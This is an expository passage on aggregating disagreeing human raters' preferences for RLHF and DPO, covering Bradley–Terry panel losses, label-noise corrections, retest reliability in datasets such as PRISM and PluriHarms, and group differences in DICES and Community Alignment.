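The loss uses only unanimous panels. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's odds of picking the first answer are e^d, where d is the difference in utility between the first answer and the second for that rater. The odds that a panel unanimously picks the first answer rather than the second are the product of its members' odds, which is e raised to the sum of their utility differences. So with K types, a unanimous panel favours the first answer with probability σ(K × d̄), which depends only on the average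 utility difference, d̄.

In panels of five that match the 60–40 population, three members gain 2 points from the gentle answer and two lose 4. Out of 10,000 panels, about 2 unanimously pick the gentle answer and 16 unanimously pick the blunt one. The blunt answer correctly wins, but the developer discards more than 99.8 percent of the panels.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with four or more types, no loss can recover the correct average while also learning from split panels, at least among losses that depend on the answers only through the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give them. Their proof considers panels in which all but two members are almost certain of their choices, and these certainties cancel out in the average. The correct result then depends on the other two members. The loss can have its minimum at the correct average for every combination of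 those two members' probabilities only if its value on a split panel doesn't depend on the trained model.

To avoid this problem, a developer can fit a separate reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and train on data relabeled with the average. This uses every choice, but the developer has to train and store a model for each type and know who belongs to which type. Types are hard to infer from the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result showing that two-way choices can't identify hidden types, so rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Averaging the models also adds up utilities correctly only if all types have the same β.

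### A circle, a language model and a survey

Shirali and colleagues' smallest experiment uses a circle of 40 numbers, from which both the prompt and the answer are drawn. A third of the simulated raters most want the prompt's own number, a third want the number 10 places before it, and a third want the number 10 places after it. Utility falls with distance from a rater's ideal answer. The answers 10 places from the prompt have the highest average utility, but ordinary DPO trained the model to prefer answers near the prompt's own number, much as the Borda count would. The correction made the model favour the answers 10 places away, and increasing it beyond its theoretically recommended strength brought the model closer to the best policy. Training on unanimous panels also produced a model close to the best policy.

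For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. They took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices, and replaced the human labels with labels from three types of simulated rater. One type preferred long answers, another short ones and the third medium-length ones. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with the true average on 17,104 new pairs.

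| | One anonymous choice per pair | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Unanimous panels did better than the ordinary method in all five runs, by 1 to 9 percentage points for the policies, but some of the improvement may come from using more choices. For each pair, Shirali and colleagues kept simulating new panels until one was unanimous, so each label took at least three choices, and an average of 12 if all three types were indifferent. The ordinary method got one choice per pair. The researchers tested the correction based on linked labels only on the circle.

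The third experiment starts from real answers to 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Shirali and colleagues grouped the respondents by party leaning and estimated each group's utilities from how often it gave each answer. They calculated the Borda ranking that would result if raters compared some options more often than others. Changing these frequencies could alter the ranking on 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option on 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23 percent of the comparisons to other options was enough. Average utility doesn't depend on which options people compare, so this variation comes entirely from the method.

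On most questions, however, the Borda count and average utility agreed, and Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the parties often answered alike. The estimates also treat each party as a single noisy chooser. If 70 percent of Republicans give some answer, the model assigns all of them a mild preference for it. This repeats, within each party, the mistake the study criticises.

### Anonymous choices with an extra assumption

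Two other methods work with raters who appear only once. One is the sign estimator, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose in *The Sign Estimator*. It changes the training loss to depend on which answer wins each comparison, not on the margin. In simulations with artificial personas, it disagreed with the population's true preferences 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for standard RLHF. Aiyer and Shao note that it assumes symmetry in how people's utilities differ. The 60–40 example isn't symmetric, and the majority picks the wrong answer in it.

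Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the time each choice takes. In their model, a rater accumulates evidence for one answer or the other until it reaches a boundary, so strong preferences lead to fast choices. In simulations, the error of the pooled Bradley–Terry model stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of their estimator kept falling. They also tested the estimator on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The reference direction for this test was itself an estimate, the average of Bradley–Terry fits to each person's choices. On a measure where 1 means an exact match with that direction, their estimator scored about 0.998 and the pooled model 0.993 to 0.994, so both were close.

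The estimator requires everyone to have the same boundary, or equivalently the same β. Otherwise, a rater who is slow because they are cautious would look like one who hardly cares.

### A noise level for each rater

Some methods estimate β instead of assuming it is the same for everyone. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let β depend on rater characteristics such as age and fit it together with one reward function that all raters share. Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward function and the estimates of β. This gives careful raters more influence than careless ones, which is sensible if everyone wants the same thing.

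But when a group wants something different, the model can represent this only through β. Suppose the two groups in the 60–40 example differ in age. The model fits perfectly if it rates the gentle answer 2 points better for everybody, with β = 1 for the 60 percent and β = −2 for the 40 percent. A negative β means people tend to pick the answer they like less, so the model counts the minority's choices of the blunt answer as evidence *for* the gentle one. Liu and colleagues allow negative values and interpret them as inexpert or even adversarial behaviour.

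Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied a related method to real ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, Raj fitted a straight line that converts a reward model's score into that rater's rating, and pulled unreliable lines towards the population's. The typical error in predicting new ratings fell by 8.6 percent, from 25.5 points to 23.3. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3 percent, because a rising line doesn't change the order of the answers. Most of the improvement came from raters' offsets, which cancel in a comparison of two answers. The slopes could matter for an average, but a steep slope may mean either that a rater stretches the scale or that they care more.

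### Adding wrong labels on purpose

A simpler kind of simulation starts with a real dataset and swaps some of its labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with between 0 and 50 percent of the labels swapped at random. With up to 30 percent swapped, a model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, still ranked more than 61 percent of pairs correctly. But its average score difference between the two answers in a pair halved when 16.3 percent of the labels were swapped. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the difference halved at 32.6 percent.

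Random swaps change choice probabilities linearly, so they shrink the margin between answers but preserve their order as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped. If an answer wins 80 percent of its choices and 30 percent of the labels are swapped, it still wins 62 percent. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing labels with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3 percent to 80.4 percent when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7 percent when half were. Meaningless labels don't necessarily produce neutral scores. With half of the labels swapped, the models in *Aligning to Illusions* ranked answers by length.

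Since random swaps are so regular, a developer who knows their rate can undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for robust DPO, which does this for a swap rate of ε:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss for the label as recorded) − ε × (loss for the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, each label counts as 4/3 of a vote for the recorded winner and −1/3 of a vote for the loser. If an answer should win every time and a fifth of the labels are wrong, it gets 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1 vote per label, which is correct.

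The correction works the same way if nobody made a mistake and a fifth of people actually prefer the other answer, so it would erase their preference. The estimates of ε that developers might use are large. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF as noise. Setting ε to 0.39 would make the correction turn a genuine 60–40 split into about 95–5.

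### Errors that fit the method

Noise of this kind is also unlikely to resemble real errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows a standard protocol, swapping the labels of a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that real disagreement is more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

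The simulations of people with different wants have the same weakness. Shirali and colleagues' raters follow the Bradley–Terry model that the loss assumes, and Echenique and colleagues' simulated raters share a boundary, as the estimator requires. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) acknowledge in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that they built their artificial data from their own proofs. Such tests can find mistakes in a derivation and show how much data a method needs, but they can't show whether people err in the way the method assumes.

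Changing one assumption can make a method fail. In the earlier example, the raters who lose from a switch to blunt answers have β = 0.5 because they are reading in a foreign language. If each panel has one rater who gains and one who loses, about 60 percent of the unanimous panels favour the switch, although it lowers average welfare. The loss function that was exact in theory now gives the wrong answer, and adding more panels increases the developer's confidence in that answer without correcting it.

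Linked labels have a similar problem with bias. If healthy raters underrate the gentle answer because they misjudge what illness is like, they will probably do so in both linked choices. The correction then treats the mistake as part of what they want.

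## Asking the same person twice

A developer can measure part of a rater's error by asking the same question again. Suppose a rater scores the gentle answer twice, a week apart. If what she wants hasn't changed, her two reports are v₁ = u + ε₁ and v₂ = u + ε₂, and subtracting one from the other removes u:

v₁ − v₂ = ε₁ − ε₂

If the errors in a person's two reports are independent and each has variance σ², the difference between the reports has variance 2σ². The developer can therefore estimate the error variance by collecting these differences from many raters and halving their variance, without knowing what anyone wants.

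The subtraction also removes any error that the rater makes both times, so a healthy rater who always underrates the gentle answer by 4 points looks perfectly accurate. More generally, if each error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation r, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r), so the retest misses a share r of the error variance. The error also looks smaller if the rater remembers her first score and repeats it. But if she has really changed her mind, the error looks larger than it is.

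### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in which people often construct a preference while they are answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

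Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply both ideas to people who rate AI systems, using two datasets. In PRISM, people around the world scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them helpfully.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared numerical summaries of the prompts' meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent. Neither figure is a proper retest result, because many pairs contained two different questions.

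### Real repeats in PRISM

Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater may have scored the answers differently because one was better.

The same problem probably affects the paper's much higher median inconsistency rate of 56.4 percent per PRISM rater. That figure matches an appendix that uses a pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9 percent of them inconsistent, rather than the 683 pairs. Pairs in that pool appear to be matched by prompt alone, and PRISM raters often scored several models' answers to one prompt. When Ghafouri and colleagues raise the required similarity from 0.60 to 1.00, the inconsistency rate stays between 54 and 55 percent. They present this as a robustness check, but if the pairs measured retest error, the rate should fall as the prompts become identical.

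In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all the same. The scores in these exact repeats differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the repeats by the likely cause of the difference.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 by one person |
| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
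| Fault in the measurement | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these cases because the scores were far apart, so the table doesn't show how often people give similar scores twice, and it doesn't follow that 57 percent of all ratings have no opinion behind them. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Unstable scores for a greeting also matter less than unstable scores for an answer about a diagnosis.

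### The same request in different words

No one in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts instead. To create the PluriHarms prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each seed prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions per seed. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in harm and that the other three made the same request in different words. On those three pairs, 70.8 percent of raters' score differences were 15 points or less, and 16.7 percent were over 30.

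| Topic of the pair | Differences over 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

On the app pair, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, yet the averages are only 1.1 points apart, as we would expect if the errors were independent and averaged to zero. The reactor pair has about as many large differences, but its average fell by 14.9 points. With about 90 raters, independent errors would typically move the average by only 2 or 3 points. Either the second request really is less harmful, or its wording biased raters in the same direction.

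Inattention could explain some of the large differences. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the dataset excludes people who failed any of three attention checks, and that the remaining raters gave clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and clearly harmless ones 7. The Goldman Sachs pair supports their reply. Almost everyone agrees that its prompts are harmless, so a random click would usually land more than 30 points too high. If about 4 percent of ratings were random clicks, that would explain all the large differences on that pair. The same rate would explain only a small part of the 22 and 24 percent on the other two pairs.

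### What this means for 5 raters and for 1,000

If these differences follow a normal distribution and 16.7 percent of them exceed 30 points, their standard deviation is about 22 points and their variance is about 470. The error variance of a single rating is half of that, 235, which gives a standard deviation of about 15 points. This estimate is rough, because the share of differences within 15 points would imply a smaller standard deviation. A few very large swings therefore probably account for much of the variance.

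The table shows the typical error in an average of ratings. The second row adds an error of 7.5 points shared by all raters. Each wording of the reactor prompt would have this error if the true average were halfway between the two wordings' averages.

| Kind of error | 5 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors only | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Independent errors plus a shared error of 7.5 points | 10.2 points | 7.5 points |

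The independent errors matter with five raters but hardly matter with 1,000. If a prompt's true average is 60 and those errors are the only problem, the average of five ratings will fall below 50 about 7 percent of the time. On a scale from 0 to 10, the error variance of a single rating would be about 2.4, less than half the value of 5 in Pivato's example.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

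Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, which is the most worrying result for averaging. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and found a correlation of −0.65 between that ratio and the rater's average harm score. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If inconsistency measures error, the less consistent raters' errors don't average to zero, and including those raters makes the social objective too permissive.

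However, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated the inconsistency ratio from prompts they had grouped by theme, such as child harm or privacy, rather than from repeated questions. For each theme, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected for the same number of prompts picked at random from everything that person had rated. A rater who correctly distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score.

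The scale's upper limit can also make strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones. For example, a lenient rater might score five child-harm prompts 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five other prompts 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. A strict rater would score every prompt 40 points higher, but because the scale stops at 100, the child-harm prompts get 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. On the child-harm theme, the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.30 and the strict rater's is about 0.13. The strict rater therefore looks more than twice as consistent, even though neither has made a mistake and they agree about which prompts are worse.

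At the bottom of the scale, the same effect makes lenient raters look consistent, so the overall result depends on the mix of themes. Since many themes are serious harms, this could explain part of the correlation. But real carelessness could produce the same pattern, because random clicks average 50, which lowers a careless rater's average if careful raters score above 50. Repeating some prompts exactly would help separate the two explanations.

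Removing inconsistent raters also has smaller effects than the abstract of Ghafouri and colleagues' paper suggests. It reports that this shifts average ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6. For the verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half disagreed with panels from the whole group on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent), and panels from the less consistent half disagreed with the whole group on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure seems to combine both comparisons. Some borderline prompts would also flip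 with a random half of the raters, and the appendix doesn't report that comparison.

Even 17 changed verdicts would matter if the removed raters had been careless, but some of them may sincerely see less harm in the prompts. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores on the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it got the group's average scores instead. So part of the disagreement between raters is stable, and it reflects differences in their values, how they use the scale, or the mistakes they repeat.

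### Kidney choices over two weeks

Studies of moral choices include many more real repeats. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues had people choose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the choices appeared in each of ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them to make repeats harder to recognise.

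In the larger of the two studies, with 52 people, participants picked the patient they usually chose over 99 percent of the time when the choice was easy, and between 85.8 and 87.9 percent of the time in three controversial cases. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason for them. Their answers also changed more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, which supports methods that infer how strongly people feel from how often their answers change.

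Boerstler and colleagues warn that instability can make a group's verdict uncertain. In one case, the leading patient got 52.9 percent of all choices, while individuals were 86.4 percent stable. That verdict is uncertain mainly because only 52 people answered. Having so few people adds a standard error of about 5 percentage points, whereas independent wavering across about 924 answers adds about 1, so asking each person another ten times would barely help.

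The study also compared statistical models of people's choices. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 79.6 percent of possible choices, and models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each same-person model used a single session, while the models of different people used all their sessions and so were less noisy. On the same-person measure, even an artificial participant that followed a fixed rule scored only 88.6 percent.

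Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. The real rate may be higher, because those who came back for at least three sessions were probably more conscientious than the rest of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks.

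Some of the inconsistency between a person's answers could be real moral change. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, and Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show whether they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds, while explaining their reasoning, about whether a fact was relevant. Such a change would count as error in a retest, although the later answer may be closer to what the person wants on reflection.

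If people's views were steadily changing, their answers should differ more after longer gaps. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. So over a few days, most of the instability looks more like noise than lasting change, though this could be different over years.

### Repeated choices between AI answers

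There is much less retest data on AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two personalised answers they would rather receive, and ten of them made 75 of these choices again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time.

A person who picks one answer with probability p will make the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 0.8, the chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.68. So the result fits people who pick the answer they prefer 80 percent of the time, assuming all the choices were equally difficult. By the same formula, someone who picks their usual kidney patient 86 percent of the time gives the same answer both times only about 76 percent of the time. The choices between AI answers seem less stable than even the controversial kidney choices, but ten people are too few to be confident.

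When people had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent for "slightly better". We would expect a difference in this direction, but with so few choices, a 15-point gap could easily be chance.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much more stability when people rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they repeated ratings after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, equivalent to 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which would count as inconsistent in PRISM. The raters agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, so much of their disagreement may come from stable differences in how they understood the question.

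### Removing people who waver

Because the "slightly better" choices had low consistency, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, though they say nobody yet knows whether this improves reward models.

One objection is that developers should model the noise better instead of discarding data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A three times out of four may weakly prefer A, and that training on such choices can be defensible. But they argue that ordinary noise models don't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to irrelevant wording. A better model would have to represent those wording effects explicitly.

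The second part of this reply is stronger than the first. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, someone with no preference who chooses at random counts as indifferent, which is about right. The effect of wording is a worse problem because it can push many people in the same direction, and a noise model can't identify that effect from one wording alone.

Removing people who waver can also bias the average, even if the developer identifies them correctly. Suppose the gentle answer is better by 1 point for 90 people and worse by 4 points for another 10. The average difference is +0.5, so the gentle answer should win. With β = 1, the 90 waver much more than the 10 because their preferences are weaker. If the developer asks everybody four times and keeps only those who always give the same answer, about 26 of the 90 and 9 of the 10 remain. The average difference among those who remain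 is about −0.3, so the blunt answer wins.

A developer can still use exact repeats to find people who click at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They estimate that repeating 5 percent would add about $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the errors are roughly normal, a developer can use 20 repeats to estimate a person's error variance to within about a third in either direction. That is precise enough to tell random clicking from careful rating, but not to rank ordinary raters.

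## Datasets in which many people rate the same material

When many people rate the same answers, a developer can measure how much people differ from each other, rather than just how much one person wavers when asked the same question twice. The ratings can also show whether people differ by age, sex, country or other traits. If they do, a developer who recruits mostly from one group will get a skewed average.

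### Splitting the variance

Suppose every rater in a dataset rates every answer once. A statistician can then write each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + answer + person + (group × answer) + residual

The answer part is how far an answer's average lies above or below the overall average. The person part is how generous a rater is in general, including any generosity shared by the rater's whole group. The group × answer part is how much more a group likes one particular answer than its general generosity and the answer's general popularity would predict. The residual is whatever remains.

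General generosity doesn't affect a comparison between answers that everyone rates, so group differences can change which answer wins only through the group × answer part.

In the example about bad news, 600 people give the gentle answer a 7 and the blunt one a 6, while another 400 give the gentle answer a 4 and the blunt one a 9. Each person's two ratings average 6.5, so the person part is zero. The ratings have a variance of 2.65, of which the difference between the answers' averages explains 0.49. How the remaining 2.16 divides depends on what the developer knows about the raters.

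| Part of the variance | Developer knows who is in the 600 and who is in the 400 | Developer knows only who is over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Group × answer | 2.16 | 0.09 |
| Residual | 0 | 2.07 |

The last column assumes that half of the raters are over 50, and that 50 percent of the older raters prefer bluntness, compared with 30 percent of the younger ones. Age explains only 3 percent of the variance, although a pollster would call that gap large. The residual is 78 percent, even if no rater has made a mistake.

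In real data the residual also contains error. Even repeated questions can't separate the mistakes a person makes every time from that person's tastes.

### How three datasets were built

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents ratings of chatbots' answers by 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Participants described their backgrounds in a survey and then rated answers, many of them on controversial subjects, without any guidelines on what a good answer is. They wrote their own prompts, so nearly every prompt has only one rater. If Italians gave lower ratings than Mexicans, the Italians might be stricter or might have asked harder questions, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of the rater from the effect of the answer.

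*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Community Alignment, a dataset that partly fixes this problem. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made 233,319 comparisons. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people judged the same set of answers. That is enough to study disagreement across many prompts, but not to estimate preferences precisely on any one prompt, because with 10 raters the share who prefer an answer has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

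DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, comes closest to the ideal design. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, and removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people from a pool of 173 in the United States and India.

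### How much groups explain

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures on group differences in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. On average, about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

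Ali and colleagues report that men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 percent higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, so the differences in the share of raters are smaller than they sound. If 30 percent of women called a response toxic, 26 percent of men would. If 40 percent of White participants called a response emotionally aware, about 49 percent of Black participants would. Conservatives also gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, with odds 27 percent higher. Age made a reliable difference only to ratings of helpfulness, and country made no reliable difference to any of the five qualities.

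By a rough calculation, such gaps explain little of the variance in ratings. On the regression's scale, toxicity ratings by people of the same sex have a variance of at least 3.29, and the difference between the sexes adds about 0.01, so sex explains at most 0.3 percent of the variance. The gap between Black and White participants was larger for sensitivity, another of the five qualities, but would explain at most 1.6 percent even if the two groups were equally large.

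Agreement within groups supports this. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.38 among men, 0.38 among women, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. So two men who rate the same response disagree 62 percent as much as they would by chance.

However, the regression estimates only whether a group gives higher or lower ratings overall. It has no group × answer term, which could change the choice between two answers and would be hard to estimate with three raters per response. The full DICES design is much better suited to estimating it, but Aroyo and colleagues' published comparisons mostly concern agreement within groups, and the result depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance, while White raters most often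 chose their group's most popular label. A group can score high on the second measure and low on the first. For example, if each rater calls a random 10 percent of conversations unsafe and the rest safe, about 90 percent of raters will choose the most popular label for each conversation, although they agree no more than expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues compared the same five countries in a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with a speech. Most sets of answers ranged either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Social scientists identified these two dimensions because they separate countries well in surveys about religion, abortion and national pride. On everyday requests, the five countries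 looked much alike, while people within each country varied widely.

Some of that variation within countries must be noise. Each person saw only about seven prompts on each dimension, and Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of a chatbot's default answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time. That leaves about three choices per dimension. A person who picked at random would score 0, 0.5 or 1 on each choice, and an average of three such scores has a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. So people's scores would vary widely even if nobody had any leaning. The similarity between countries is a firmer result, because random choices largely average out across 3,000 people.

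How much people disagree also depends on what they are shown. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and could get a religious or a secular reply. If every reply is secular, religious and secular raters may look as if they want the same thing. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a language model, only 15 percent of sets, averaged across models, included an answer with traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 percent, so they used that method for Community Alignment. A small group × answer part may therefore mean only that the answers were too similar.

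### A small difference in a large crowd

The within-group correlation is the degree to which two members of a group depart from the whole population's average in the same direction on the same answer. For two equally large groups that differ only in their averages, it is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance. With the sensitivity ratings from Ali and colleagues, this gives

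ρ = 0.053 / 3.34 ≈ 0.016

By the formula for correlated raters, 1,000 people who all belong to one of these groups are worth about 60 independent raters as a guide to the average of both groups. A million are worth about 63. For toxicity ratings and sex, the correlation is about 0.003, and 1,000 raters of one sex are worth about 250. (These are low estimates, because differences in individual generosity add to the total variance and so reduce the correlation.)

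The developer can avoid this loss by hiring 500 people from each group. The two groups' deviations then cancel, and all 1,000 raters count in full.

This calculation applies when a developer uses a score by itself, for example to block every answer above some level of toxicity, but not when the developer compares two answers. It doesn't assume that the shared departure is a mistake.

### Several acceptable answers

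Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing people to pick a winner. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya did so in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. If half the raters pick each date, they may disagree, or they may all think both answers are fine. In the second case, average welfare hardly depends on which answer the assistant gives.

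Chua and colleagues let raters accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three raters per prompt. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of the raters. They conclude that choosing a single winner discards answers that people legitimately support.

But random clicking would give the same result. The raters accepted 65 percent of all answers. If each rater had accepted each answer independently with that probability, an answer would win a majority of three raters 72 percent of the time, and 80 percent of prompts would have at least two such answers. Requiring unanimity doesn't help much either. In the data, 21.5 percent of prompts had two or more answers that all three raters accepted, against about 18 percent expected by chance.

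The raters' written reasons are better evidence that they weren't clicking at random. In one case, two of three accepted an answer about workplace solidarity with Gaza because it balanced moral principle against the risk to a career, although all three had accepted a more pragmatic answer. We still can't infer from the 79 percent figure how often several answers are really valid. More raters per prompt would help, because if they clicked at random, every answer's acceptance rate would approach 65 percent.

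### Shared values or a shared misreading

Suppose a dataset shows a clear group × answer effect, with raters under 30 giving the gentle answer a 4 and older raters giving it a 7. The younger raters may want bluntness, in which case their ratings should count as they stand. Or they may share a bias, because they have little experience of serious illness and misjudge how the blunt answer would feel. The ratings would be the same in both cases, even if the developer repeated the question.

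This problem occurs in DICES. A safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and the crowd's majority disagreed with the expert on 34 percent of them. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on only 4 percent. Independent errors can't explain this. If each rater independently reached the expert's verdict even 60 percent of the time, then by Condorcet's theorem a majority of about 100 raters would rarely miss it. So the raters must share something, which could be a more relaxed standard than the expert's or a failure to notice the same harms. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

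Their data could help explain the gap because raters answered separate questions about misinformation, bias, endorsements and other concerns. If the gap is largest for misinformation, raters may not have known that a claim was false. If it is largest for brand endorsements, raters more likely disagree with the company's policy.

For the diagnosis example, a developer could collect several kinds of further data:

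- Answers to factual questions that bear on the rating, such as how often patients who hear the figures early later regret it. If young and old give different answers, part of the gap may be a mistake.
- Ratings after a random half of each age group has read accounts by patients. If the gap shrinks, missing information probably caused some of it, although the accounts could also introduce a bias of their own.
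- Ratings by young people who have had such a diagnosis. If they rate like older people, the healthy young were probably misjudging, unless illness itself changes what people want.

Written reasons are cheaper to collect, and Community Alignment has them for 44 percent of its comparisons. They can reveal that a rater misread a prompt, but they are less useful for detecting misjudgements the rater isn't aware of.

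### When groups use a word differently

Groups can also give different ratings because they interpret the question differently. One group may call an answer helpful if it is complete, and another if it helps the patient cope. The groups could agree on which answer is more complete and which better helps the patient cope, yet still give opposite ratings for helpfulness. This is a case of measurement non-invariance, in which people with the same opinion give different ratings depending on their group.

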